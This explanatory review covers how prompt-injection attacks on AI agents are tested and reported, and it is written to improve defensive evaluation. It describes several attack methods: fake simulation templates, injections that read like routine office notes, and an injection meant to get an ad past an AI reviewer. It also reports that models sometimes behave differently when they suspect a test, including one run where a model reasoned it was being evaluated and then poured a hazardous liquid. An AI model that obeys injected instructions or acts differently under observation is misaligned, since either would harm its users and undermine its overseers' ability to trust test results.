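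Some researchers test a real agent in a controlled setting. *LivePI* (2026) ran OpenClaw on a cloud server with a working command line, email, three chat services and a cryptocurrency wallet. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) also used a real copy of OpenClaw, but the researchers owned every account and email address and ran the payment service Stripe in its test mode. Such tests include more of the surrounding software without harming strangers, though a payment in test mode may skip checks that would stop a real one.

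The critics' preferred tool is also a harness. It creates temporary repositories on the real GitHub, with separate accounts for the attacker and the defender, and attacks them automatically. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the real system a test needs to include, which depends on the claim being tested. A simulated mailbox is enough to compare two models, but a claim that outsiders can steal from a particular company's assistant has to be tested on that assistant's actual configuration.

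### Whether agents recognise a test

A simulated mailbox might also make the agent suspect a test and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) groups the clues that models mention when they suspect a test. They may notice artificial details such as mock websites, remember a published benchmark, or infer from the situation that someone is testing them. A well-known suite such as AgentDojo could provide all three kinds of clue.

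*SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. Some of its hazardous tasks require a single reply, and others require the model to control the robot step by step. Where their reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect they were being evaluated in 19% of the single-reply cases and 6% of the step-by-step cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it voiced suspicion and 39% of the runs where it did not.

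The difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard might make the model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer, but then decided that it was probably supposed to pour the liquid, and poured it. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

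If the whole difference were causal and a model suspected a test in a fifth of runs, its measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%. This error is modest, but models may also recognise tests without saying so.

The size and direction of the effect vary across other experiments. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, though the direction varied by model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added or removed statements of suspicion in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

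None of this work measures prompt injection directly, and an agent that suspects a test could be either more or less resistant to it. The agent might check more carefully for injected instructions, or it might follow them because it decides the consequences aren't real. The fake simulation template in the Gray Swan competition may have worked partly by encouraging the second reaction.

In the competition, attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on coding agents, whose scenarios came from real transcripts, and 4.8% of attempts on tool-using assistants, whose tools were often simulated. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic material better because it resembles their safety training. But the tasks and goals also differed, so a test of realism would need to keep the same injections and change only the artificial details around them.

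### Injections found on the public web

Real attacks have so far been much cruder than those in the best harnesses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. Across this archive and two smaller sources, they found 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Many had purposes other than theft, such as helping website owners protect their content or detect AI crawlers.

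The researchers then gave 100 of these injections to 13 models asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received the page's code, which often reveals that an instruction is hidden from human readers. The test didn't use tool-calling agents, so it can't show how often a real agent would have taken a harmful action.

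Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data, but little sign of the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Some attackers have more practical aims. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

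The low success rates suggest that a harness with a strong optimizer overstates the risk that the average web page poses to an agent today. But both web scans began by searching for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would tend to miss the injections that were best at evading filters in adaptive tests, which often read like routine office notes. The archive also leaves out private email and most social media, where an attacker could choose a particular victim.

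### How soon a result expires

A vulnerability rate describes a particular combination of model, tools, safeguards and attack, so it can become outdated when any of these changes. In the replays after the Gray Swan competition, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Model settings can also affect the rate. On Kimi K2, the attacks succeeded in 30% of cases with reasoning and 35% without it.

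Giving an agent new tools can make an old test result irrelevant, even if the model hasn't changed. If the email assistant couldn't make payments when the harness tested it, its perfect record against payment fraud doesn't show whether it will resist such fraud once the company connects it to a bank account.

A low rate can also become outdated without any change to the target, because someone finds a better attack. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in coding tests with 200 attempts per case. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment with reasoning on, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model may be weaker or the attacks may have improved, but either way the earlier 0% was a poor predictor of the later rates.

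Google's security team doesn't expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Opus 5's record of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios should be read with that in mind.

Fixed attacks become less informative once developers have them. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, so a later model may resist those attacks because it was trained on them. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models. A developer can quickly and easily check whether a known weakness has returned by rerunning attacks that once worked after every update. If they all fail, the developer still needs a new search to find out whether small changes would make them work again.

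### What a report needs to include

*LivePI* sets a good standard for describing a target. It gives OpenClaw's exact version and build, the operating system, the firewall settings, and the tools and accounts the agent could use. To interpret a success rate, a reader also needs to know:

- the model's version, reasoning setting and system prompt, and which safeguards were on;
- where the attacker could write, and what the attacker could see and know;
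- which optimizer and attacking model the test used, and how many attempts it allowed;
- what the users asked for, and which actions the attacker wanted;
- how the harness decided that an attack had succeeded, and what the rate is a share of;
- the date of the test, and how often successful attacks worked again.

Publishing the attack texts would make a test easier to check, but it would also help attackers. Gray Swan released its software and some attacks on open-weight models, and it offers to run the full set for researchers.

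Reporting where the failed attacks stopped is also very useful. Suppose a harness sends 100 injections to the email assistant. The assistant reads 60 of them and tries to forward the bank statement in 20 of those cases, and the mail rule lets 2 of the 20 through. The overall success rate is 2%. A company with a similar assistant but no mail rule should expect a rate closer to 20%, or about 33% if its assistant also reads every message.
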